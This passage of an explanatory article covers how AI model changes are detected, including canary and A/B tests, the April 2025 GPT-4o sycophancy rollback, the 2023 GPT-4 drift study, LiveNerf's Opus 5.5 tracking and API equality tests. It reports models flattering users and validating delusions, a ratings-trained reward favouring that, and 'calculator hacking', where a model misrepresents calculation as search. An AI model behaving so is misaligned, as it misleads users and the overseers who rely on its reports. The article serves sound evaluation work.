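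The fresh-baseline rule applies only partly to AI models. A company can start a new copy of the old model, but it can't give the control group new users. People in both groups are used to the old model, so only those given the new version meet something unfamiliar. Their early reactions may reflect the new version's novelty as well as its quality.

### Wrong verdicts

Google's automatic tests check for relative changes, such as a rise of more than 5% in a measurement. These tests work very badly when the normal value is close to zero. If the control crashes once in a million requests and the canary twice, the crash rate has doubled, but the service owner probably doesn't care. Davidovič and Beyer say this limitation has caused little trouble in practice because it is easy to work around.

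It could matter more for AI models, whose most serious misbehaviour is often rare. Suppose a harmful kind of answer appears in one conversation in 10,000 and a new model doubles that rate. Detecting that doubling reliably takes about 235,000 conversations in each arm, so a live test with few users might easily miss it.

A faulty canary can also pass if it runs under easy conditions. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so Google warns against testing at a quiet time of day. Comparing the old and new versions at such a time can miss these faults because both receive the same light traffic.

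Adding more measurements also makes false alarms more likely. If a release must pass 12 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of harmless releases will fail at least one. Google's handbook recommends perhaps a dozen measurements at most. Davidovič and Beyer found that measurements that stay steady in a healthy service and move sharply in an unhealthy one are surprisingly rare.

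To reduce false alarms, the analysis service records how each check turned out in similar releases. If a check has failed often enough, the service predicts another failure and ignores it. This lets the service adapt when a new version behaves unusually but correctly, though an engineer who keeps resubmitting a faulty version can eventually get it to pass.

Suppose a check passed in all 18 previous releases, and the service predicts a pass as long as more than 80% of past runs passed. A faulty version then fails five times in a row. The pass rate is now 18 out of 23, or 78%, so the service treats failure as normal and ignores a sixth failure. This example weights every run equally, but the real service also takes into account each run's age and similarity. Emerson's blockage detector has a similar weakness because it can relearn its normal noise level from a line that is already blocked.

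Despite these weaknesses, Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also report noticeably fewer formal outage reviews among teams that use it, although those teams may differ from the rest in other ways. They considered a controlled experiment in which the service would deliberately ignore some failures, but decided that outages vary too much in size to give a clear result.

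### The GPT-4o update

A higher crash rate is always bad, but it is less obvious which changes in a chatbot's personality are bad. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update. It ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, and safety tests aimed mostly at malicious use. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length to judge its behaviour. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which works like a canary but measures people's reactions. OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers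 shown side by side, and patterns of use.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says their concerns were about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval rather than the testers' doubts.

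OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a less flattering account from a New York Times investigation. According to the investigation, the update won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results than to its staff's misgivings.

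The A/B test had a concurrent reference, but that did not help, because the problem was in what OpenAI measured. The company says its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, which suggests a worse problem than missing data. In simplified form:

measured gain = gain from better answers + g × increase in flattery

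Here g is the effect of flattery on the users' ratings. If g were zero, the test would have missed the sycophancy. OpenAI's remark suggests that g was positive, in which case the sycophancy raised the ratings and looked like an improvement. Adding more users or using a better-matched control group would only have made the estimate of this misleading gain more precise.

The way OpenAI trained the model made the A/B result even weaker evidence. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the model was better. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not it has become more useful.

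OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, adds that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery that pleases someone in the first conversation may become tiresome or harmful after a month, and a brief A/B test can't measure that.

Users also preferred a later xAI model to its predecessor, and it too was more sycophantic. *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that xAI sent a growing share of live traffic to early builds of the model over two weeks, and that users preferred it to the previous model in 64.78% of blind comparisons. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4, compared with 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. The rate measures how often the model goes along with a wrong answer suggested by the user, for instance that sodium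 bicarbonate contains nitrogen.

The figures show that a company can't infer from a preference test that sycophancy has stayed the same. Grok 4.1 may have won for reasons other than sycophancy, however, and agreeing with a factual error is narrower than the behaviour that caused trouble in GPT-4o.

### Faults in both versions

Even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. If two versions both flatter users in 10% of conversations, the difference is zero and the new version passes. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had sycophancy problems of its own. Google's service likewise tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, and Davidovič and Beyer say that it does not try to establish "absolute health".

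The limit matters more when a company updates a model often, because each new version becomes the control for the next. Suppose a company blocks any update that raises sycophancy by more than two percentage points. Ten updates could each add one point and pass, leaving the model ten points worse than the original. Also sending some traffic to the original version would reveal the accumulated change, but not any sycophancy the original already had.

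A new version can also affect the control group. The canary and the control often share databases and networks, so a canary that overloads a database may slow both groups. The difference between them then understates the damage. Google also describes a case in which the canary's reply to a customer's first request changes the second request, which goes to the control. A chatbot could have the same problem if the old model had to continue a conversation that the new one began. Keeping each user on one version would prevent most of this mixing.

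Google therefore recommends absolute measures as well, such as a fixed limit on the error rate. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a maximum acceptable rate of sycophantic answers, whatever the previous version's rate was.

### What OpenAI changed, and live tests in 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on indirect evidence or testers' impressions alone, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to improve its offline and A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

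In 2026, OpenAI's safety reports began to show the opposite disagreement, with results worsening offline but not in live tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but that undesirable responses about self-harm did not increase in "online experimentation". OpenAI also reported no increase in undesirable responses during live tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, whose offline decline on emotional reliance was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a statistically significant decline on the self-harm test, again without an increase in the live experiment. Each time, OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

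Both results could be correct. The offline tests use deliberately difficult, adversarial conversations, while most live conversations are ordinary. The company also runs at least some of its offline tests without the extra safeguards that protect ChatGPT's users, and those safeguards could hide a decline in the model during live use. But the live experiments may have been too small to detect an increase in something rare. Unless their minimum detectable effect is known, a finding of no increase is weak grounds for setting aside a significant offline decline.

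OpenAI can also test a new model on real conversations before any user receives it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a delayed form of what Google calls traffic teeing, in which engineers copy each live request to the new version and discard its reply. OpenAI's researchers take recent conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last answer, and have the candidate model write a new one. An AI grader then looks for misbehaviour in the new answers. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to live traffic to check whether they predicted the model's behaviour correctly.

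Williams and colleagues compared this method with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Among misbehaviours whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts of the actual rates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they were better for the rates that changed most.

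The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers ran a zero check, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates still didn't match, so most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

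Before a release, OpenAI could run the same check on the outgoing model, whose live rates are already known. If the old model shows some misbehaviour half as often in the simulation as in live traffic, researchers could double the forecast for the new model. This correction assumes that the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which is the parallel trends assumption applied to ratios.

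A replay can't show how users would react to the new answers, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. But a replay doesn't require control over live traffic, so outsiders can run one too. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Replaying these older conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

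## Repeating a fixed test over time: GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026

People outside an AI company can't split its traffic between versions, so they usually ask a model the same questions on different dates and compare the scores. In the best-known attempt, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley reported in July 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had changed greatly. Critics soon showed that the most quoted result depended on the choice of questions. In autumn 2026 an independent developer ran a more careful test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and detected no change, though the test could have missed a moderately large one.

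### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By mid-2023, many enthusiasts were convinced from their own use that GPT-4 had got worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. At the time, the company offered two dated snapshots of the model, from March and June, through its API (the interface that other software uses to send requests). For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to both snapshots, and also to two snapshots of the older GPT-3.5.

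The result that drew most attention concerned prime numbers. The researchers asked whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime and told the model to think step by step. In Fortune, Confino (2023) reported that ChatGPT's accuracy on this simple problem had fallen from 98% to 2%. The paper's third version, from October 2023, has a revised prime test and covers eight tasks instead of the original four:

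| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Correct answers | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct answers | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
| Multi-step factual questions | Exact matches | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
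| Easy programming problems | Code accepted as written | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Medical exam | Correct answers | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact matches | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that the "same" service can change substantially within a few months. They thought many of the changes happened because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In June it mostly did not follow the request to think step by step, and the average length of its answers to the prime question fell from 638 characters to 4.

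Because OpenAI still served the March snapshot, the researchers did not need a stored baseline. They could put the same questions to both versions through the same API and score the answers the same way. They also ran a zero check on the opinion survey by asking each version of GPT-3.5 the same questions twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March version's opinions changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, so chance alone could not explain the shift.

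The programming result shows how a grader can treat two versions unequally even when it applies the same rule to both. The researchers sent each answer straight to an online judge, which ran it as a program. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add formatting marks around its code, and the judge rejected them. Once the researchers stripped out everything that wasn't code, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With only 50 problems the improvement is uncertain, but the apparent collapse came from the formatting. (The June version had still disobeyed an instruction to return only code, which could break software that depended on it.)

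GPT-3.5 can't serve as the reference arm in this study, because OpenAI had changed it too. On the prime test, GPT-4 lost 32.9 points and GPT-3.5 gained 26.6, so subtracting GPT-3.5's change from GPT-4's would give a fall of 59.5 points, which neither model had. But because the two scores moved in opposite directions, a fault that made the June test harder for every model is unlikely to explain GPT-4's loss.

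### A test made only of primes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that these were prime too, while the June version almost always guessed that numbers were composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

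Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first applied to radar operators and later to human perception, has a standard way to separate an answering habit from an ability to tell two things apart. The measure is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of primes that the model calls prime, and the false-alarm rate is the share of composites that it calls prime. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(97.7%) is about 2. A model that can't tell primes from composites has a d′ of zero, whichever answer it gives more often.

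This is another differential measurement, with primes in one arm and composites in the other. A greater readiness to answer "prime" raises both rates, and the subtraction cancels it as long as the two z values move equally. Three invented models show the effect:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on both kinds | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser, before | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| Guesser, after | 5% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
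| Competent model, before | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2 |
| Same ability, more reluctant to say "prime" | 50% | 2.3% | 74% | 2 |
| Competent model, before | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2 |
| Reduced ability, no change of habit | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1 |

A test made only of primes measures only the hit rate. On it, the guesser's score falls by 90 points and the reluctant model's by 34, while the score of the only model whose ability declined falls by 15. Adding composites and computing ordinary accuracy corrects the result for the guesser but not for the reluctant model, whose score still falls by ten points. Only d′ is correct in all three cases.

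### What the revised test shows

For the later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, drawn at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000. They also published how often each model gave each answer, which is enough to calculate d′:

| Version | Primes called prime | Composites called prime | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 29.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.9 |
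| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 15.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 30.2% | 1.6 |

The first column contains the well-known fall from 98% to 2%. Most of that fall came from GPT-4 becoming less likely to answer "prime", whatever the number. The average of the two z values, which measures this tendency, dropped by 3.1, about twice the drop in d′. But d′ also fell, from 2.5 to 0.9. The June figure is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.3, because GPT-4 called only 12 primes and one composite "prime", but the fall is too large to be due to chance.

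This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version couldn't distinguish primes from composites, probably because their composites were harder. They used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of composites between 1,000 and 20,000 meet that condition, and about two thirds of all composites in the range end in an even digit or a 5. GPT-4's March version correctly rejected 70% of the random composites, which is about what a model would score if it rejected numbers with those endings and called nearly all the others prime.

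It is still disputed whether the March version actually checked numbers for factors. Chen and colleagues read eight of its step-by-step answers, judged the logic mostly sound, and found that seven reached the right conclusion. In one of the eight, the model divided 4,323 by 3 and wrongly reported a remainder. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the model often listed a number's possible factors and then declared it prime without dividing by any of them.

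The happy-number task gives stronger evidence that GPT-4's working had once been useful. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually leads to 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. In March it scored 83.6% with answers spread over the whole range, so a habit of giving the same answer can't explain its success. In June it scored 35.2% and usually answered "one", which would have scored about 33% if given every time.

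Chen and colleagues also asked the happy-number questions without the instruction to think step by step. Without it, the March version's score fell from 83.6% to 27.0%, while the June version's changed little, from 35.2% to 32.0%. These figures suggest that the June version had stopped showing its working rather than lost the ability to do it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what a model can do (capability) and what it does in response to a particular prompt (behaviour). They add that the distinction is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working.

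Zou told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### LiveNerf's measurements of Claude Opus 5.5

If a provider withdraws a model's old snapshot, or changes the model without making a new snapshot, outsiders can't run the two versions side by side. They have to compare new scores with a stored baseline, so they need to know how much the scores vary when nothing changes. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model ten times on the same 150 maths problems with the same settings. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least three points. Comparing the runs question by question with a paired statistical test produced no false alarms, but this doesn't show that the test would have detected a real decline.

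LiveNerf, an open-source project, applies the stored-baseline method to a model in public use. "Nerfing" is gamers' slang for weakening something, and users often accuse AI companies of doing it to a model in the weeks after its launch. The project's developer began collecting data on 24 September 2026, about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so the project would have missed any change before then (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*).

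NinjaHawk first screened 2,336 questions from tests of science, general academic knowledge and competition mathematics, asking the model each one four times. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt. It got roughly 97% of the questions either right all four times or wrong all four times, and such questions are little use for detecting small changes. LiveNerf therefore uses a fixed panel of 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Every day it runs these and a control set of 12 questions through the same version of Claude Code, with fixed prompts and grading.

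Choosing questions this way magnifies small changes. A fall of 6.6 points on the panel is about five more wrong answers. If the other questions in the pool were unaffected, the score on all 2,336 would fall by only 0.2 points.

It also creates a trap. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of producing exactly one wrong answer in four attempts, which would put it among the uncertain questions. On later days the model would go back to answering it correctly 95% of the time. If LiveNerf had used the screening answers as its baseline, the panel score could have drifted upwards for this reason alone. LiveNerf's baseline comes instead from the first ten days of running the finished panel:

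| Period | Accuracy | Change from baseline, ± standard error | Median length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | – | 588 tokens |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 tokens |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 tokens |

Neither change met the threshold NinjaHawk had set in advance. The minimum detectable effect is about 6.6 points for each ten-day period. With a standard error of 1.8, the more usual criteria of a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detection would give 5.0 points. LiveNerf's figure is probably higher mainly because it uses a stricter threshold of 99% confidence. The 95% confidence interval for the last period runs from a fall of 5.0 points to a gain of 2.0, so the data are consistent with either a modest decline or no decline.

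NinjaHawk doesn't explain what the 12 control questions are. If they are easy ones that the model always gets right, they could reveal a kind of fault that the panel detects poorly. Suppose a server fault ruined a random 5% of answers. The panel score would fall by only 2.9 points, too little to detect. But if LiveNerf asks the model each control question once a day, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the 120 control answers in a ten-day period would fail. However, easy questions would not reveal a small decline in reasoning, and the same model answers both sets, so the control set can't serve as a frozen reference model.

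### Deliberate changes as a test of the test

NinjaHawk also ran positive controls to find out which changes LiveNerf could detect. Two of them lowered the model's reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much it works on a problem before answering, and a third substituted the older Claude Opus 5:

| Deliberate change | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
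| Low instead of high effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

Accuracy fell each time, but none of the drops was significant even at the usual 95% level. The daily measurements are more precise than these short trials. If the true effects equal the estimates, ten days of them would detect a switch to low effort about 98% of the time, to medium effort about 40%, and to the older model about a third of the time. NinjaHawk accepts that LiveNerf's accuracy scores can't rule out such a substitution.

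The choice of questions may partly explain the weak result on Opus 5. Two models are easiest to tell apart on questions that one always solves and the other usually doesn't. The screening dropped every question that Opus 5.5 always got right, which removed many of the questions on which Opus 5 was most likely to do worse. A project looking mainly for substitutions would do better to screen both models and keep the questions on which they differ.

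Output length was a much clearer signal than accuracy. In the daily runs, the median length never moved more than about 3% from its baseline, whereas medium effort cut output by 26%. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not lower the reasoning effort for all of LiveNerf's requests, but weaker evidence against a change affecting a small share of them, which might hardly move the median. Length would also have been informative in 2023, when GPT-4's answers to the prime question became 99% shorter. But a model can become more concise without becoming less accurate, so a change in length shows that something has changed, not whether the answers are worse. Statistical tests on the whole distribution of a model's outputs develop the same idea.

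### Faulty answer keys

NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, including two later dropped from the panel. Eight had answer keys that looked wrong, and about 30 were ambiguous. The original benchmarks probably have a lower fault rate, because a capable model tends to give varying answers to badly written questions, so a search for questions with varying answers will collect bad ones.

NinjaHawk documented the faults but left the panel as it was, which was the right decision for measuring change. As long as the key stays the same, an unchanged model should get the same average score. Correcting the key halfway through would have created a jump like the one in the CORE-Bench scores.

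The faults still make the test less sensitive. Suppose the model becomes ten points less accurate on every question. On a question with the wrong key, giving fewer correct answers might raise the score. If scores rose by ten points on all eight of those questions and didn't change on the 30 ambiguous ones, the measured fall would be (42 − 8) ÷ 80 × 10, or about 4.3 points. In this pessimistic case, the test would miss a decline it could otherwise have detected.

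### Launch-day and running baselines

Nerf Bench, another tracker, indexes each model to its own launch-day score. A decline in the first week therefore can't affect the baseline, as it can with LiveNerf's ten-day baseline. But a single day's score is noisier. With LiveNerf's panel, it has a standard error of about 4 points, so comparing a later ten-day period with launch day would give a standard error of about 4.2 points, instead of 1.8 with a ten-day baseline. If the launch-day score happened to be 4 points too high, every later score would look 4 points too low, and further testing would not remove the error.

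The tracker described in aistupidlevel.info's *AI drift detection* uses a running baseline instead. Each day it compares the model's median score with the average so far and adds up the shortfalls, less a small allowance for noise. This method, the Page-Hinkley test, can detect a small, persistent decline because the shortfalls accumulate, but it raises the alarm some days after the change.

A running average also falls as the model declines, which hides part of the drop it is supposed to reveal. Suppose a model scores 80 for three days after launch and 74 from then on, and the average covers every day so far. By the twelfth day the average has fallen to 75.5, so that day's score is only 1.5 points below it. Ignoring the allowance for noise, the shortfalls over the nine bad days add up to about 23 points, compared with 54 against a fixed baseline of 80. Early declines are therefore the hardest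 for this method to detect, and they are the ones users complain about most.

### What a concurrent reference would add

The 2023 study would have gained little from adding a frozen model, because the March snapshot already served as a concurrent reference. The study's main flaw was that its test set contained no composite numbers, and testing another model only on primes would not have fixed that.

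LiveNerf has more to gain, since it compares readings taken weeks apart. A frozen model could reveal drift from the test software or the computer running it, including drift that hid a real decline in Opus 5.5. It would also add noise. If both models were equally noisy and their errors unrelated, the results would be:

| How often the frozen model runs | Standard error of the change | Minimum detectable effect |
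|---|---|---|
| No frozen model | 1.8 points | 6.6 points |
| As often as Opus 5.5 | 2.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Four times as often | 2.0 points | 7.4 points |
| Ten times as often | 1.9 points | 6.9 points |

Running the frozen model as often as Opus 5.5 would reduce the typical total error only if the shared drift exceeded 1.8 points. Running it four times as often would lower that threshold to 0.9 points. LiveNerf already fixes its questions, prompts, grading and harness, so the remaining shared drift may well be smaller than either figure. If so, a frozen model would be more useful for occasionally checking the test setup than for subtracting its score every day.

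Finding a suitable one could also be difficult. NinjaHawk chose the 78 questions because Opus 5.5 was unsure of them, and a weaker open model might get nearly all of them wrong, so its score would hardly respond to drift. Giving it separate questions at its own level would restore its sensitivity, but the two arms would no longer share their questions.

A cheaper option for trackers that follow many models is to use the other models as references. Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved* reports small changes in its benchmark scores since 16 October 2026. On one task, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and other models all fell by exactly 0.07. Separate changes to separate models would be unlikely to produce the same figure, so Fronset suspects that something about the task changed, though it hasn't identified a cause. A tracker that compared Opus 5.5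 only with its own past scores would have recorded a decline, but subtracting Grok 4.7's change from Opus 5.5's gives zero.

Providers might update any of these reference models during the month. Using the median change across many models reduces that risk, because one or two updates would barely affect the median. Subtracting the median also adds little noise. If ten reference models are as noisy as the main one and their errors are independent, subtracting their average raises the standard error by only 5%, and subtracting their median raises it by slightly more. However, subtraction fully cancels a shared effect only if it is the same size for every model. On Fronset's language-identification task, every model with a reported change declined, but by amounts ranging from 0.07 to 0.28, so subtracting the smallest fall from the largest would still leave a fall of 0.21.

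## Testing whether an API still serves the same model

An accuracy score records only whether each answer is right or wrong. This is partly why LiveNerf's scores could not rule out a switch from Claude Opus 5.5 to an older model. Several research groups have developed tests that compare the outputs themselves. These tests need no answer key, and the cheapest costs 14 cents a year. But they respond to changes in hardware and software as well as in weights, so an alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse.

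### Two samples of answers

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, each prompt has a distribution of possible answers.

The tester sends the same prompts to two endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model), or to one endpoint on two dates, and then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

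Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the idea to companies that host Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own copy as the reference arm. They compared the two sets of answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = similarity within the reference + similarity within the API − 2 × similarity between them

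Each term in the MMD is an average over pairs of answers, and a pair's similarity depends on how many positions have the same token in both answers. Suppose the answers are single words. The reference model returns "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, while the API returns "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Two reference answers match 52% of the time, two API answers match 82% of the time, and a reference answer matches an API answer 58% of the time. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.82 − 1.16, or 0.18. If the distributions were identical, it would be zero because the ordinary variation in the answers would cancel. A test at temperature zero would get "red" from both and miss the change.

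Comparing outputs position by position can miss changes in how words are combined. If the reference outputs "red car" and "blue van" equally often, and the API outputs "red van" and "blue car" equally often, the MMD is zero although the two never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because the measure works well with few samples. They asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, ten times each on average. The test's median detection rate for altered models was 77.4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Some of these models were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save money. Others carried a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.

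### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. They included all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

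A local copy doesn't run on the provider's hardware or at the provider's numerical precision. To avoid failing an honest host for using 16-bit arithmetic, the researchers ran the local copy at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

A failed test doesn't prove that a provider altered the weights. The researchers requested temperature 1 from every endpoint, so repeated answers should have varied. In one example, all three of Perplexity's continuations attributed a book to St. Martin's Press, 1988, while the reference's three differed from one another. Perplexity could have produced this pattern by running the original weights at a lower temperature.

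Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test can miss small changes to a model. Commercial APIs often return text without marking the tokens, so the text has to be compared character by character, which makes the test less sensitive. In simulations, this version always detected a copy of Llama-3.1 8B quantised to 4 bits, but it detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate. Together, which had disclosed that it used quantisation, passed every test.

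### Why identical requests get different answers

Answers can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round as they add and the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the type of chip and on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), concluded that changing load, and therefore changing batch size, is the main reason nearly all endpoints give varying results. One customer's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service.

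Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged from that word on. The researchers ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24, but only 1.0 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed almost all of this variation.

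In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of the additions in the layers that do most of the calculation, and those layers then gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. They also traced some differences to Llama 3.2's standard template, which inserts the current date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight compared different prompts. This alone made the answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts differ between GPUs. The same problem affects comparisons with a baseline stored on an earlier day, but normally not comparisons between two endpoints queried on the same day.

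A provider's serving arrangements may also change constantly. OpenAI's older API returns a code with each response that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, using one prompt and fixed settings. Each dated model name, which users generally treat as a fixed version, returned between 37 and 163 different codes. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's responses. The codes don't show whether the answers changed, but their variety suggests that a tester should sample an endpoint many times before deciding what its normal behaviour is.

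### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the chosen token. They give the probabilities as natural logarithms, so −0.5 means about 61% and −1.2 about 30%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that probabilities can reveal variation too small to change the chosen token.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and repeats the request. It averages each candidate token's log-probability before and after the suspected change, then calculates

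S = the average, over all candidate tokens, of |mean before − mean after|

Here is an invented example with two candidates and three readings on each date:

| Reading | "The", before | "The", after | "X", before | "X", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.48 | −0.58 | −1.16 | −0.96 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.52 | −0.62 | −1.24 | −1.04 |
| Mean | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.00 |

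The means moved by 0.10 and 0.20, so S is 0.15. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain this. It pools the six replies, divides them into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, and recalculates S each time. Only the original division, and the same division with the two groups swapped, give an S as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With three replies a side, the p-value can therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold. With ten a side there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can fall to about 0.001%.

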